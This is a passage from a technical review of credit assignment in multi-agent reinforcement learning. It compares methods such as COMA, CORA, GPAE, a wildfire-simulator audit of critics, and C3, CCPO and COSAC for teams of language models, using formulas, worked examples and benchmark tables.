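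| SMACv2, 10 Protoss units a side | 75.8 | 53.0 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 0.5 |
| SMACv2, 10 Terran units a side | 75.0 | 40.0 | 34.7 | 37.6 | 2.5 |

On the six SMACv2 tasks, MACA beat MAPPO by 21 to 35 percentage points. The attention network alone doesn't explain this gain, because with only MAPPO's average as the baseline, the same network won 79.2% of the marine battles and 55.8% of the ten-a-side Protoss battles, close to ordinary MAPPO. With only COMA's counterfactual average, it won less than 1% of either. That average still helped as part of the mixture, since removing it from the full method lowered the win rate by 9 points in the marine battles and 14 in the Protoss battles.

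### Dividing credit among coalitions

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core*, calculate credit for groups too, but reverse COMA's comparison. Their method, CORA, keeps the actions of a group C, called a *coalition*, and averages over what everyone else might do:

A(C) = E( Q(s, u_C, others' actions) ) − V(s)

For a coalition of one, the advantage A(C) is the agent's single-agent action value minus the state value. CORA then searches for agent credits Aᵢ that sum to the team's advantage and give every coalition a total of at least A(C) − ε. It minimizes the shortfall ε and favors credits that are close to equal. In game theory, the *core* is the set of divisions that give every coalition at least its own value.

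In Ji and colleagues' example, agent 1's action is worth +5 if agent 2 follows its usual policy, and agent 2's action is worth −5 if agent 1 follows its usual policy. Together the two actions are worth −5. MAPPO would give both agents −5 and discourage agent 1's good choice. CORA instead lets each agent's credit fall short of its action's individual value. The smallest shortfall that lets the credits add up to −5 is 2.5 per agent, so agent 1 gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 and agent 2 gets −5 − 2.5 = −7.5. COMA would give them 0 and −10.

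Unlike a baseline, CORA's division of credit can change the average update, but it doesn't solve the climbing game. With random play and exact values, agent 1's average credit is about −2.7 for left, −3.5 for middle and 6.4 for right, so agent 1 would still move away from left, the column with the payoff of 11.

A team of n agents has 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, so CORA samples about half of them and still needs a lot of computation for large teams. Ji and colleagues compared it with MAPPO and with HAPPO, which updates the agents one after another. CORA learned faster and won more often on all five StarCraft maps tested, with eight runs per method, but HAPPO did slightly better on one robot task. They report these results as learning curves without final figures, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

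### Observed rewards with a counterfactual baseline

Kim and colleagues designed their Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimator (GPAE) to combine COMA's separate credit with MAPPO's use of observed rewards. Its critic learns the counterfactual baseline directly, without first learning the full joint action value. Write Bᵢ(s, u₋ᵢ) for the expected return given the teammates' actions, averaged over agent i's own. Agent i's advantage is then

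Aᵢ = δᵢ,ₜ + γλ δᵢ,ₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δᵢ,ₜ₊₂ + …, with δᵢ = r + γ Bᵢ(s′, u′₋ᵢ) − Bᵢ(s, u₋ᵢ)

This is MAPPO's formula with Bᵢ in place of V. In the earlier example with one useful agent, exact versions of GPAE and COMA give the same credits, but GPAE uses the reward the team received, while COMA uses a prediction. GPAE doesn't need the joint Q-function, but it is not an independent learner because its critic still takes the teammates' actions as input.

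GPAE can also learn from recent games played under older policies. It gives less weight to steps that have become unlikely, using the factor

cᵢ = λ min( 1, ρᵢ min(η, ρ₋ᵢ) )

Here ρᵢ is agent i's probability ratio between the new and old policies, ρ₋ᵢ is the product of its teammates' ratios, and η is about 1.05. If agent i's policy hasn't changed but its teammates' actions are now only 30% as likely as before, the factor falls to 0.3λ. If the teammates' actions have become twice as likely, η stops this increase from cancelling out most of a fall in agent i's own ratio.

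Kim and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps with five seeds on SMAX, a faster reimplementation of SMAC. The final win rates, in per cent, were as follows:

| Task | GPAE with older games | GPAE with current games only | MAPPO | COMA | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 87.3 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 93.7 | 8.8 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
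| 10 marines against 11 | 98.5 | 47.5 | 36.4 | 1.3 | 32.8 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 80.4 | 75.3 |
| SMACv2, 5 units | 81.0 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 54.0 | 59.5 |
| SMACv2, 10 units | 75.0 | 69.0 | 63.5 | 47.4 | 62.1 |

When trained only on current games, GPAE beat MAPPO on every task, by about 5 points on average. Reusing older games added 37 points on average, nearly all of it on the first three tasks. MAPPO did not reuse older games, so GPAE's full lead over it comes mostly from learning from more data rather than from better credit assignment. Even without the correction factor, reusing older games brought GPAE to 74.9% on the first task and 34.5% on the second.

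The gain from separate advantages was clearer on six tasks in which agents control different parts of a simulated robot. GPAE using only current data scored 6% to 43% higher than MAPPO on these tasks.

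## A wildfire simulator that checks a critic's credit

Errors in the critic would explain COMA's weak benchmark scores. Checking the credit it assigns directly requires replaying a moment with a different action, which StarCraft doesn't allow. Moghaddasi built a wildfire simulator that allows such replays, FLARE (Fireline Learning Agents in a Replayable Environment). He used it to train teams on measured credit and on a critic's credit, then compared the credit that trained critics gave to individual actions with the results of replays.

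In FLARE, fire spreads at random across a grid of 64 × 64 cells, starting from a burning square of 25 cells. Four hand crews, two dozers and two aircraft have up to 100 steps to contain it. At every step, each agent chooses one of 20 actions, which combine five moves (stay or go one cell in any of four directions) with four suppression options. The suppression options are to do nothing, wet one cell, remove half the fuel from one cell, or use the main tool of the agent's type. A hand crew's main tool clears all the fuel from one cell, a dozer's clears up to three cells, and an aircraft's wets up to nine.

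Aircraft can't drop water within one cell of a ground crew, so a crew's move may block a drop. A cleared line has to start at the edge of the map or at an existing line. Each agent sees the 21 × 21 cells around it and a rough summary of the whole fire, but not where its teammates are. The shared reward at each step is minus the burning added in that step. The final *burn score* is the average burning time per cell across the map, with each cell's time capped.

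### Replaying a fire with the same random events

FLARE can save the state of a fire and its random number generator at any moment, then restart from there with one action changed. Both versions then use the same random numbers, a technique called *common random numbers*. With separate random numbers, the difference between the two versions would mostly reflect luck. In a test under an earlier version of the rules, using separate numbers made the variance of the measured credit 934 times larger. It also made 47% of the measurements negative, although suppression can never increase burning in this simulator.

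For training, Moghaddasi calculates difference rewards by replaying a single step. The simulator advances the fire once with every agent's suppression and once without agent i's, and agent i's reward is the amount of burning its suppression prevented. Moving brings no reward by itself, but the learning algorithm adds up later rewards, so a move towards the fire can still receive credit for the suppression that follows.

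A single step is short for this task, because a cleared line might stop the fire ten steps later. By then the line is present in both versions of the replay, so the crew that built it gets no credit. Agents don't seem to have prolonged fires, though in principle this could earn them more reward than putting the fires out quickly. On a test fire that Moghaddasi chose in advance, the team trained on difference rewards put it out by step 69, with a burn score of 4%. Its ground crews mostly wetted cells at the edge of the fire, which works immediately. Teams trained on the shared reward or on a critic's credit let the same fire burn until step 100 and scored about 18%.

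### Four training signals

The main experiment trains MAPPO with four different signals, using eight seeds for each. Every finished team then fights the same 30 new fires. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle four of the eight seeds:

| Signal | What each agent receives | Burn score (lower is better) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The team's reward | 26.6% | 26.1–26.9 |
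| Local reward | The number of cells it treated on or next to burning cells | 24.7% | 24.0–25.8 |
| Difference reward | The burning that its suppression prevented in that step | 20.9% | 19.1–22.8 |
| Learned credit | The counterfactual advantage from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% | 26.6–27.4 |

Difference rewards beat each of the other signals in all eight pairs of runs with the same seed. A comparison with the local reward helps explain why. The local reward also gives each agent its own signal, and it beat the shared reward in all eight pairs, but it rewards two crews for treating the same cell and rewards suppression that saves nothing. Rewarding the burning prevented instead lowered the score by about another four points.

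Ground crews could wet cells without using up any water, which might have favoured difference rewards. Moghaddasi therefore limited the ground crews' water, allowed lines to start from burned ground as well, and retrained the teams. With both changes, teams trained on difference rewards scored 11.3%, against 17.5% for the local reward and 21.2% for the shared reward.

These are large gains for the same number of real steps, although difference rewards also need up to eight extra one-step simulations per real step. Under the earlier rules, a hand-written strategy still beat the resulting teams in two of five scenarios, one with three separate fires and one with more aircraft. That strategy had access to the whole fire and every agent's position.

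Learned credit did 0.4 percentage points worse than the shared reward on average, within the one-point margin that Moghaddasi had set in advance for treating the two as practically equal. The other three signals all go through MAPPO's usual advantage calculation, but learned credit replaces it, so this comparison tests COMA's advantage calculation as a whole rather than the credit alone.

### Attempts to repair the learned credit

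Four of the eight policies trained on learned credit had stopped changing. Each policy converts scores into action probabilities, and the program limited these scores to between −10 and 10. Once all the scores are outside these limits, small changes to them don't affect the probabilities, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. Two of the frozen policies always chose the same action as each other and got identical results on all 30 fires.

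But freezing doesn't explain the poor result. The four policies that could still learn averaged 26.9%, compared with 26.7% for the shared reward with the same seeds. Moghaddasi also removed the limits and retrained all eight. Learned credit then scored 27.3%, and the shared reward, retrained the same way, scored 26.6%.

Another repair gave the critic information about actions the agents hadn't taken. At 128 randomly chosen decisions per update, the simulator replayed four of the 19 alternatives for one step, and the critic trained on the results. This lowered the burn score to 26.9%, but the critic still did worse than the shared reward in all eight pairs. In a trial with three seeds, a separate output layer for each type of agent didn't help. Under the earlier rules, Moghaddasi had tried twelve combinations of critic settings, and none beat the shared reward.

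### Comparing the critic's credit with replays

To find out whether the credit itself was wrong, Moghaddasi took the critics from the four original runs whose policies could still learn. The audit of each critic had five steps:

1. The team played eight new fires with its finished policy, and the simulator saved one random moment from each.
2. For each of the eight agents at that moment, the simulator tried all 20 actions while keeping the teammates' actions the same.
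3. It continued each version to the end of the fire, with every agent following its finished policy and reacting to what it observed.
4. It did this 16 times with different random events, using the same events for all 20 actions each time.
5. From the average returns, Moghaddasi calculated each action's counterfactual advantage and compared this measured credit with the critic's credit.

This takes 20,480 replays per critic. The replays run to the end of the fire, so the measured credit includes the later effects that the one-step difference rewards leave out.

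All four critics predicted returns well. *R²* measures how much of the variation in returns the predictions account for, and 1 is a perfect score. The other quantities are root mean squares, multiplied by 1,000:

| Seed | R² for returns | Error in predicted return | Size of measured credit | Error in critic's credit | Credit error ÷ measured credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 11.7 | 0.14 | 1.26 | 8.8 |
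| 4 | 0.91 | 15.9 | 0.12 | 1.79 | 14.9 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 11.6 | 0.07 | 1.12 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 13.4 | 0.17 | 2.09 | 12.2 |

The critics' credit estimates were about 9 to 16 times too large. Giving every action zero credit would have been much more accurate, because the error would have been only as large as the measured credit.

Even these ratios are probably too low, because noise makes the measured credit look larger than it is. More replays reduce the noise. With 64 replays per action, at eight moments from earlier in the fires, the ratio rose to between 20 and 42. When Moghaddasi increased the replays at these moments from 16 to 256 for one critic, the ratio rose from 20 to 34.

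The high R² values are less impressive than they look, because a critic could probably predict much of the return from the time left and the size of the fire alone, without using the agents' actions. The original moments ranged from step 18 to step 96, and much more can still burn after step 18 than after step 96.

### Accurate returns with inaccurate credit

Suppose an agent can attack a fire, wait or withdraw, and chooses each a third of the time. Its choice has little effect on how much will burn:

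| Action | True return | Critic's prediction | True credit | Critic's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | −60.0 | −54 | +0.1 | +1 |
| Wait | −60.1 | −56 | 0 | −1 |
| Withdraw | −60.2 | −55 | −0.1 | 0 |

The predictions are wrong by about 5. If returns differ between fires with a standard deviation of 20, errors of that size still give an R² of about 0.93. Most of the error is the same for all three actions, so it cancels out of the credit. The remaining errors are only about 1, but they make the credit ten times too large and rank withdrawing above waiting.

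The audited critics had the same problem. Their errors in credit were 84% to 90% smaller than their errors in predicted returns, so most of the error canceled. But the errors in returns were roughly 80 to 160 times larger than the measured credit, so the error that remained was still much larger than the credit.

Such small differences between actions are common. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that in the Atari game Seaquest, the values of the two best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15.

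The critic also gets no feedback at that moment about the actions an agent didn't take. If the agent in the example attacked, training compares only the −54 predicted for attacking with what happened next. If the critic predicted −58 for withdrawing instead of −55, this comparison wouldn't change, but the baseline would fall from −55 to −56 and the credit for attacking would double from 1 to 2. Moghaddasi proves that, for a critic that can assign any value to any action, fitting the returns of the actions taken does not determine the values of the others, and therefore does not determine the credit.

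A neural network is more constrained because it generalises from similar moments. But with 25.6 billion joint actions, it will almost never have trained on the exact alternatives it has to evaluate.

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that critics can look more accurate in training than they are. When single agents learned a simulated robot walking task, their value networks fitted the training targets well, even on new data, but were off by about 50% from the true returns. The targets are partly the network's own earlier estimates, so matching them doesn't guarantee accuracy. The networks were still useful as baselines, since agents trained without one earned almost ten times less reward. FLARE's critics assigned credit wrongly even though they passed the stricter test of predicting replayed returns.

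### Scale errors and the order of actions

PPO rescales the advantages in each batch, so credit that was ten times too large for every action would produce the same updates as correct credit. The exaggerated scale therefore can't by itself explain why learned credit failed.

The critics also made errors that rescaling can't correct. In 19 to 47 of each critic's 64 cases, none of the 20 actions changed the outcome in any replay, so the right credit for each action was zero. The critic still gave some actions positive credit and others negative. Most of these cases came late in a fire.

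Each critic also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, dozers and aircraft, with a typical rank correlation of 0.98 to 0.99. This is suspicious because the same action has different effects for different types of agent. For example, using the main tool clears fuel for a crew but drops water for an aircraft, whose tank may be empty. Untrained critics with the same design gave equally similar rankings, so training hadn't taught the critics to distinguish between the types. But this can't fully explain the poor training results. Combining replayed alternatives with separate output layers reduced the correlation to between 0.14 and 0.30, and all three of those teams still did worse than with the shared reward.

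The audit couldn't determine whether better actions get more credit, which is the most important question. When Moghaddasi split the 16 replays into two halves, the credit measured from one half barely agreed with that from the other. Even 256 replays per action were too few to meet the precision standard he had set in advance. The results also come from only one simulator and one family of critics. The audited critics belonged to teams that fought fires poorly, and a single good action may matter more in a team that follows it up well.

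A critic's ranking of actions is easier to check when a single language model solves maths problems, because a program can restart the text from any point. *VinePPO* (2024) compared a critic's predictions with the average results of 256 continuations. The predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes, but for most of training the critic was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. When the average result of nine continuations replaced the critic's predictions, a smaller model matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time PPO took, and a larger model did so in two thirds. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) also restarts from saved text, but with teams of language models.

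Later work on single models suggests that critics can improve. In *Start Classifying* (2026), a critic trained in the usual way overestimated solutions that were likely to fail and underestimated those likely to succeed. Training it to predict a distribution over ranges of values removed nearly all of this bias. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) calculates credit as the difference between two of a critic's predictions, and this method's advantage over the alternative grew as the critic explained more of the variance in outcomes. Predicting returns well therefore seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee accurate credit.

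### Predicting rewards instead of returns

If a critic can't predict returns accurately enough, it could predict something simpler. Castellini and colleagues train a network to predict only the current step's reward. The targets for this prediction are fixed, while a COMA critic's targets change with its own estimates and the agents' policies.

Their method, Dr.ReinforceR, calculates the aristocrat utility using predicted rewards for the average over an agent's possible actions. It sums the results from the current step to the end of the episode and uses the total in a policy gradient. A second version, Dr.Reinforce, uses the true reward function to show how well the method could do with perfect predictions.

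Castellini and colleagues tested both versions on a 10 × 10 grid with teams of three, five and eight agents. They ran each method 30 times. In the rover task, agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. Both versions outperformed COMA, independent learners and an actor-critic method with a joint-action critic, though their lead shrank as the grid became crowded.

In the predator-prey task, the team earned a reward whenever a predator was within one cell of the prey. Dr.ReinforceR did about as well as the version with true rewards. Independent learners came close to both, probably because each predator can contribute without much coordination. COMA did very badly, even worse than the method that used a joint-action critic without a counterfactual baseline.

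They then checked the networks' predictions, estimating true returns by playing 100 continuations from each situation. COMA's critic generally had larger errors than the reward network, after adjusting for the different ranges of returns and rewards. In the rover task, some of its errors were larger than the whole range of true returns. In the larger predator-prey teams, its error on randomly chosen actions was very low only because the team rarely caught the prey, so nearly every return was close to zero. Accurate predictions about this bad policy did little to help the agents improve it.

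Castellini and colleagues compared the critic's values with true returns, while Moghaddasi compared the credit for each action. Both found that difference rewards can train better teams than COMA. The FLARE results strengthen the case by showing that difference rewards improve the same learning algorithm.

Castellini and colleagues could test only Dr.ReinforceR on StarCraft II, because the true rewards of untaken actions weren't available there. It almost never did worse than the other methods and clearly beat COMA on several maps with mixed units. But higher returns didn't always mean more wins, and on one map, *so_many_baneling*, COMA did better. Castellini and colleagues suggest that their method favoured actions that brought immediate rewards, such as hitting an enemy, over a strategy that would win the battle.

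The method's credit calculation gives a reason to expect this. Suppose going left leads to a place where an agent will earn 10 whatever it does next, and going right leads to a place where it will earn 0. At the next step, the method takes the agent's reward and subtracts its average reward there, which is also 10 or 0. The credit is zero either way, so the agent has no reason to go left. With exact rewards, these differences average to zero at every later step, so an action receives credit only for its immediate effect.

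Castellini and colleagues give a proof that the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged if agents see the full state, and they warn that this fails when agents see only part of it. But their proof omits the effect of an agent's current action on later states, so the guarantee doesn't hold in general even when agents see the full state. This matters little in the rover task, where every step towards an uncovered landmark immediately improves the reward.

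FLARE's difference rewards avoid part of this problem because they compare an agent's suppression with doing nothing rather than with its own average. Reaching the fire therefore leads to positive rewards later. A crew still gets no credit for the spread that its cleared line blocks in later steps. Longer replays could measure that effect, but Moghaddasi has not yet trained a team with them.

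## Credit in teams of language models

Teams of language models can train on replays that run to the end, unlike Moghaddasi's fire crews, which trained on one-step replays. This is possible because restarting a conversation often requires only its text. C3, the method in *The Trace Is the State*, runs such replays for every message in a conversation.

Language models write in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) treat a whole message as one action, partly because rewards for single tokens are a poor measure of whether a text makes sense. Each agent then makes few decisions, but each decision has an enormous number of options. With only ten plausible tokens at each position, a 100-token message has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions. COMA's baseline requires listing all of them, which is impossible, although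 an agent can sample a few.

The agents also usually act one after another. In a typical team, a Reasoner plans how to solve a maths problem, then an Actor reads the plan and writes the solution. The team earns 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. COMA would hold the Actor's solution fixed while varying the plan, so the final answer would never change and the Reasoner's credit would always be zero. A useful comparison has to let the Actor respond to each new plan.

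### MAGRPO: the same credit for every message

Liu and colleagues' method, MAGRPO (multi-agent group relative policy optimisation), avoids the problem by giving all agents the same credit. The team attempts a task G times, and every message in attempt g receives

A = R_g − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

Training then raises the probability of each agent's messages from better-than-average attempts. Like MAPPO, this method does not give each agent separate credit, but it takes its baseline from the other attempts instead of a critic. Liu and colleagues argue that centralised critics scale poorly to so many possible messages.

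In one experiment, two models with 1.7 billion parameters each were trained to summarize the same Reddit post, one writing a short summary and the other a long one. The pair earned 94.5% of the available reward, against 36.7% for the best untrained arrangement. The reward measured features such as length, shared vocabulary and the use of transition words. Since all the alternatives were untrained, the experiment shows that training helped, but not how well shared credit compares with separate credit.

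*Dr. MAS* (2026) describes a similar calculation for agents that take turns, in which the program also divides the credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In both versions, a good plan gets negative credit if the Actor then makes an arithmetic mistake.

### C3: re-running the conversation from one message

C3 stands for "credit assignment by counterfactual continuation". It works out the credit for a message in five steps:

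1. The team attempts a problem with its current policies, and the program records the conversation.
2. The program returns to the point just before one agent's message and samples n alternatives from that agent, all in reply to the same text.
3. It inserts one alternative and lets the remaining agents finish the task c times. It does the same for the others.
4. It averages each alternative's final rewards and subtracts the average for the other alternatives.
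5. PPO uses the result as the advantage for every token in that message.

For alternative j, the estimated value and the credit are

Q(aⱼ) = (R₁ + … + R_c) / c

Aⱼ = Q(aⱼ) − average of Q(aₖ) over all k ≠ j

If some alternatives have more continuations than others, the baseline gives them proportionally more weight.

Suppose the Reasoner writes four plans and the Actor tries each one four times:

| Plan | Final rewards | Mean | Mean of the other plans | Credit |
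|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.50 |
| B | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | +0.17 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.42 | −0.17 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

MAGRPO would try each plan only once. If A happened to fail and C happened to succeed, it would make A less likely and C more likely.

The alternatives come from the agent's own policy, so their average estimates the value of what the agent usually writes, as COMA's baseline does. The value of a message takes the earlier agents' messages as given but averages over the later agents' replies, so it falls between a joint action value and a single-agent one. For the last agent, there are no later replies, so the value is the joint action value.

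This works only if the recorded text contains everything that affects the rest of the conversation. The maths teams in the paper meet this condition because the program builds each prompt from the question, earlier messages and fixed templates. If a tool returns random results, the program can draw new ones from the same distribution, which adds noise but no bias. The paper calls the resulting credit "exact", meaning correct on average, so an estimate from a few continuations can still be far off.

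### Ranking plans: C3 against a critic

The C3 paper checks the credit with a Reasoner and an Actor that use Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, without further training. The researchers collected four plans for each of 500 problems and had the Actor try each plan four times. They trained a critic on 400 of these problems to predict a plan's average reward. On the other 100, they compared the critic's ranking of the plans with a reference ranking based on 16 new continuations per plan.

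A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The critic's correlation with the reference was 0.29, while C3's was 0.69 using only four continuations per plan. A second set of 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with the reference, so C3 matched the reference almost as closely as the second set did. The critic's correlation was still lower than C3's when the critic was given two or four times as much data.

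The critic was a small text encoder with an added output layer, so a larger language model might have done better in its place. C3 also needed 16 continuations for each problem it scored, while the critic needed none. The figures leave out problems where a method or the reference gave all four plans the same score, which left nothing to rank.

Four replays were enough here because the choice of plan often decided whether the team succeeded. In the wildfire simulator, where one action rarely changed much, even 256 replays were too few.

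### Training with C3

The researchers then trained two-agent teams on 7,500 maths problems with C3, MAGRPO and MAPPO. Each method produced eight final answers per problem. C3 sampled two plans and four solutions to each, which gave it credit for the plans and the solutions from the same runs. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over five seeds:

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
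|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 3.3 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 5.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 8.0 | 96.3 | 93.4 |

C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.28 percentage points on MATH500, with a 95% interval of 7.48 to 9.08. The differences on the other three tests were not statistically significant. AIME has only 30 problems, and scores on CMATH and GSM8K were already close to the maximum.

These teams could write at most 512 tokens per message. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team scored 88.5% on MATH500, more than any trained team in the table. Training with C3 raised this to 89.5% and training with MAPPO to 88.9%, based on one trained team per method. Much of the eight-point gain may therefore come from learning to finish within 512 tokens. MAGRPO reached 89.0% under the longer limit, but its training later collapsed and its final score was 1.9%.

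C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO in the longer setting (120 million versus 192 million). Two plans with four solutions each take 10 messages, whereas eight separate runs by two agents take 16. With a third agent that checked the answer, C3 used 32% fewer tokens than MAPPO and scored highest on MATH500.

### Longer workflows

With n alternatives and c continuations of each, the variance of one credit estimate due to chance in the continuations is

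σ² n / ( c (n − 1) )

where σ² is the variance of the final reward after a given message. If half the continuations succeed, σ² is 0.25. Four alternatives with four continuations each then give a variance of 0.083, or a standard deviation of 0.29. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, and the measured noise stayed within 10% of it in teams with up to ten agents.

C3's rankings nevertheless became much less reliable in most of the longer workflows. The researchers split the four continuations of each alternative into two pairs and compared the rankings that the pairs produced. They did this for the first message in each workflow:

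| Workflow | Messages per run | Rank correlation between pairs | Variance of the alternatives' true values | Noise variance of a four-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 2 | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 4 | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Three agents | 3 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Five agents | 5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
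| Ten agents | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The main change is that the first message matters less, because later agents can repair a bad start or spoil a good one. This leaves smaller differences for C3 to detect. In the ten-agent team, the first agent only restates the problem, so there is little credit to assign. Ranking that agent's messages as reliably as the two-agent team's plans would take roughly 50 times as many continuations. Later messages in the ten-agent team may matter more, but the researchers didn't test them.

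Longer workflows also spread the budget over more messages. If a team divides eight alternatives evenly among its messages, each message gets four in a two-message workflow but only two in a four-message workflow. With five or more messages, there are fewer than two alternatives per message on average, so some messages have too few for a comparison.

With four alternatives for every message and four continuations of each alternative, the number of messages grows quickly with team size. A two-agent team would write 8 alternatives and 16 replies, or 24 messages per problem. A ten-agent team would write 40 alternatives and 720 later messages, because each continuation of the first message alone involves nine more agents. Sharing runs between messages, as in the training experiment, reduces this number. The training results cover only teams of two and three agents.

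### CCPO: the result without one agent

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, proposed a simpler comparison. Their method, CCPO, trains a Thinker that writes out its reasoning and a Solver that gives the answer. For each joint run, the Solver also answers the question without seeing the Thinker's message. The Thinker's initial credit is

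Δ = R(Thinker and Solver) − R(Solver alone)

This is a difference reward with no message as the default. If the Solver gets the right answer both times, the Thinker gets zero.

Li and colleagues argue that most counterfactual methods require too much computation for long texts. Shapley values, for example, average an agent's contribution over all the subsets of the team it could join, and a ten-agent team has 1,024 subsets in total. CCPO removes one agent at a time and needs no critic. Its four joint runs and four runs by the Solver alone produce eight answers from 12 messages. This takes little computation compared with Shapley values, but C3's two-agent training setup produces eight answers from 10 messages.

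*The Trace Is the State* argues that removal measures the value of having the agent there, not the value of what it wrote. Suppose the Solver working alone would succeed 60% of the time on the problem with four plans. Removal would then give the plans credits of +0.15, −0.10, −0.35 and −0.60. The order is correct, but plan B gets negative credit even though it is better than the Reasoner's average plan. More runs wouldn't change this, because the Solver behaves differently without a plan.

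The offset makes it hard to compare credit between agents or problems, but it doesn't necessarily misdirect training. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the Solver's solo result leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged, because that result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. The C3 researchers measured the offset at 52 points where the alternatives differed in value. It averaged only 0.02 but was often much larger at individual points.

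A more serious problem comes from how CCPO pairs joint runs with solo runs. Suppose two Thinker messages both lead to correct answers, but the solo run paired with the first succeeds and the one paired with the second fails. The messages' initial credits are 0 and 1, although the difference has nothing to do with either message. CCPO then rescales the credits and subtracts their average for that question, which removes what the solo runs have in common but leaves the random differences between them. Averaged over those differences, the Thinker's credit within a question depends only on whether the joint run succeeded, as it does with a shared reward.

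CCPO can't compute the Solver's credit by removing it, because without the Solver there would be no answer. It instead trains the Solver on a mixture of the joint and solo results, with more weight on the joint result if the Thinker has usually helped. This mixture might help the Solver even if the Thinker's credit is no better than before.

Across four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, CCPO beat shared rewards by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on MATH500. Each score comes from a single run on 500 questions, so the sampling error is about two points for most of the models. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, three models gained 10 to 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5. With a different optimiser, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.4% on MATH500 with CCPO and 87.0% with shared rewards. CCPO also used more computation than shared rewards, so these results are weak evidence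 that its method of assigning credit helps.

### COSAC: estimating contributions from one batch

C3 and CCPO both need extra final answers, and scoring them can be expensive if the reward comes from a large model or a physical test. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, use only the rewards from a batch of ordinary runs. Their method first approximates the team's reward as a sum of contributions:

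R ≈ φ₁(a₁) + … + φ_K(a_K)

It finds the contributions φ by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. It uses the same kind of sum as VDN, but to predict the reward directly.

COSAC then calculates agent k's credit in two parts:

Direct effect = φₖ(aₖ) − the average of φₖ over what agent k might have done

Indirect effect = the change in the later agents' expected contributions caused by aₖ

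To estimate the indirect effect, the program samples new replies from the later agents and scores them with the fitted contributions, without collecting more real rewards.

Suppose a planner writes a detailed plan half the time and a brief one otherwise. The regression assigns 0.1 to a detailed plan, 0 to a brief one, 0.6 to a tested program and 0.2 to an untested one. The programmer tests its work 75% of the time after a detailed plan and 25% of the time after a brief one. The planner's average value is 0.05, so a detailed plan has a direct effect of 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. It also raises the programmer's expected contribution from an average of 0.4 to 0.5, so its total credit is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15.

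A sum can't represent rewards where the effect of one agent's action depends on what another agent does. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this with a game where two agents each choose a number, gaining a point if both numbers are even or both are odd and losing a point otherwise. COSAC learned more slowly than MAGRPO until the researchers added a term for each pair of actions, and then it learned faster. Adding such terms becomes harder as the team grows, because the number of combinations rises quickly.

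Regression also needs the same actions to recur, and free-form messages rarely repeat. COSAC therefore sorts messages into groups. For multiple-choice questions, it groups them by the answer chosen. For programming, it uses a text encoder to group messages with similar content. Two messages in the same group get the same fitted value, even if only one contains a serious mistake.

In a simulated game with ten agents and four actions each, COSAC's *regret*, the reward lost while learning, was 0.102, compared with 0.125 for MAGRPO and 0.273 for C3. All three had the same number of reward evaluations, but C3 used many of them on alternatives, which left fewer for policy updates. With two agents, MAGRPO did slightly better than COSAC.

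Deshmukh and colleagues also trained four small language models to answer ten science questions. When the reward required the agents to agree on the correct answer, COSAC finished with an average reward of 0.91, against 0.84 for MAGRPO and 0.65 for C3. When each agent earned reward for its own correct answer, MAGRPO finished slightly ahead of COSAC.

On ten programming tasks, a team of four agents lost 61% less reward during training with COSAC than with MAGRPO. One task accounted for 81% of the improvement in average reward, and without that task the reduction was 24%. COSAC did better than MAGRPO on four tasks, worse on four and equally well on two. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs, so COSAC mainly helped the team learn faster on a few tasks.

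C3's poor results here don't contradict its success on maths problems. Checking a maths answer against a key takes almost no resources, so it makes sense to count the text the agents write. In their simulated game, Deshmukh and colleagues instead count reward evaluations, which matter more when each one takes a lot of resources.

### When a conversation can't be restarted

The maths teams read only recorded text, but many agents also use outside systems. If an agent edits a database or sends an email, returning to an earlier point in the conversation doesn't undo the change. The next agent may then see edits from several alternatives in the same database. *The Trace Is the State* calls such cases *hidden state* and gives no guarantee for them.

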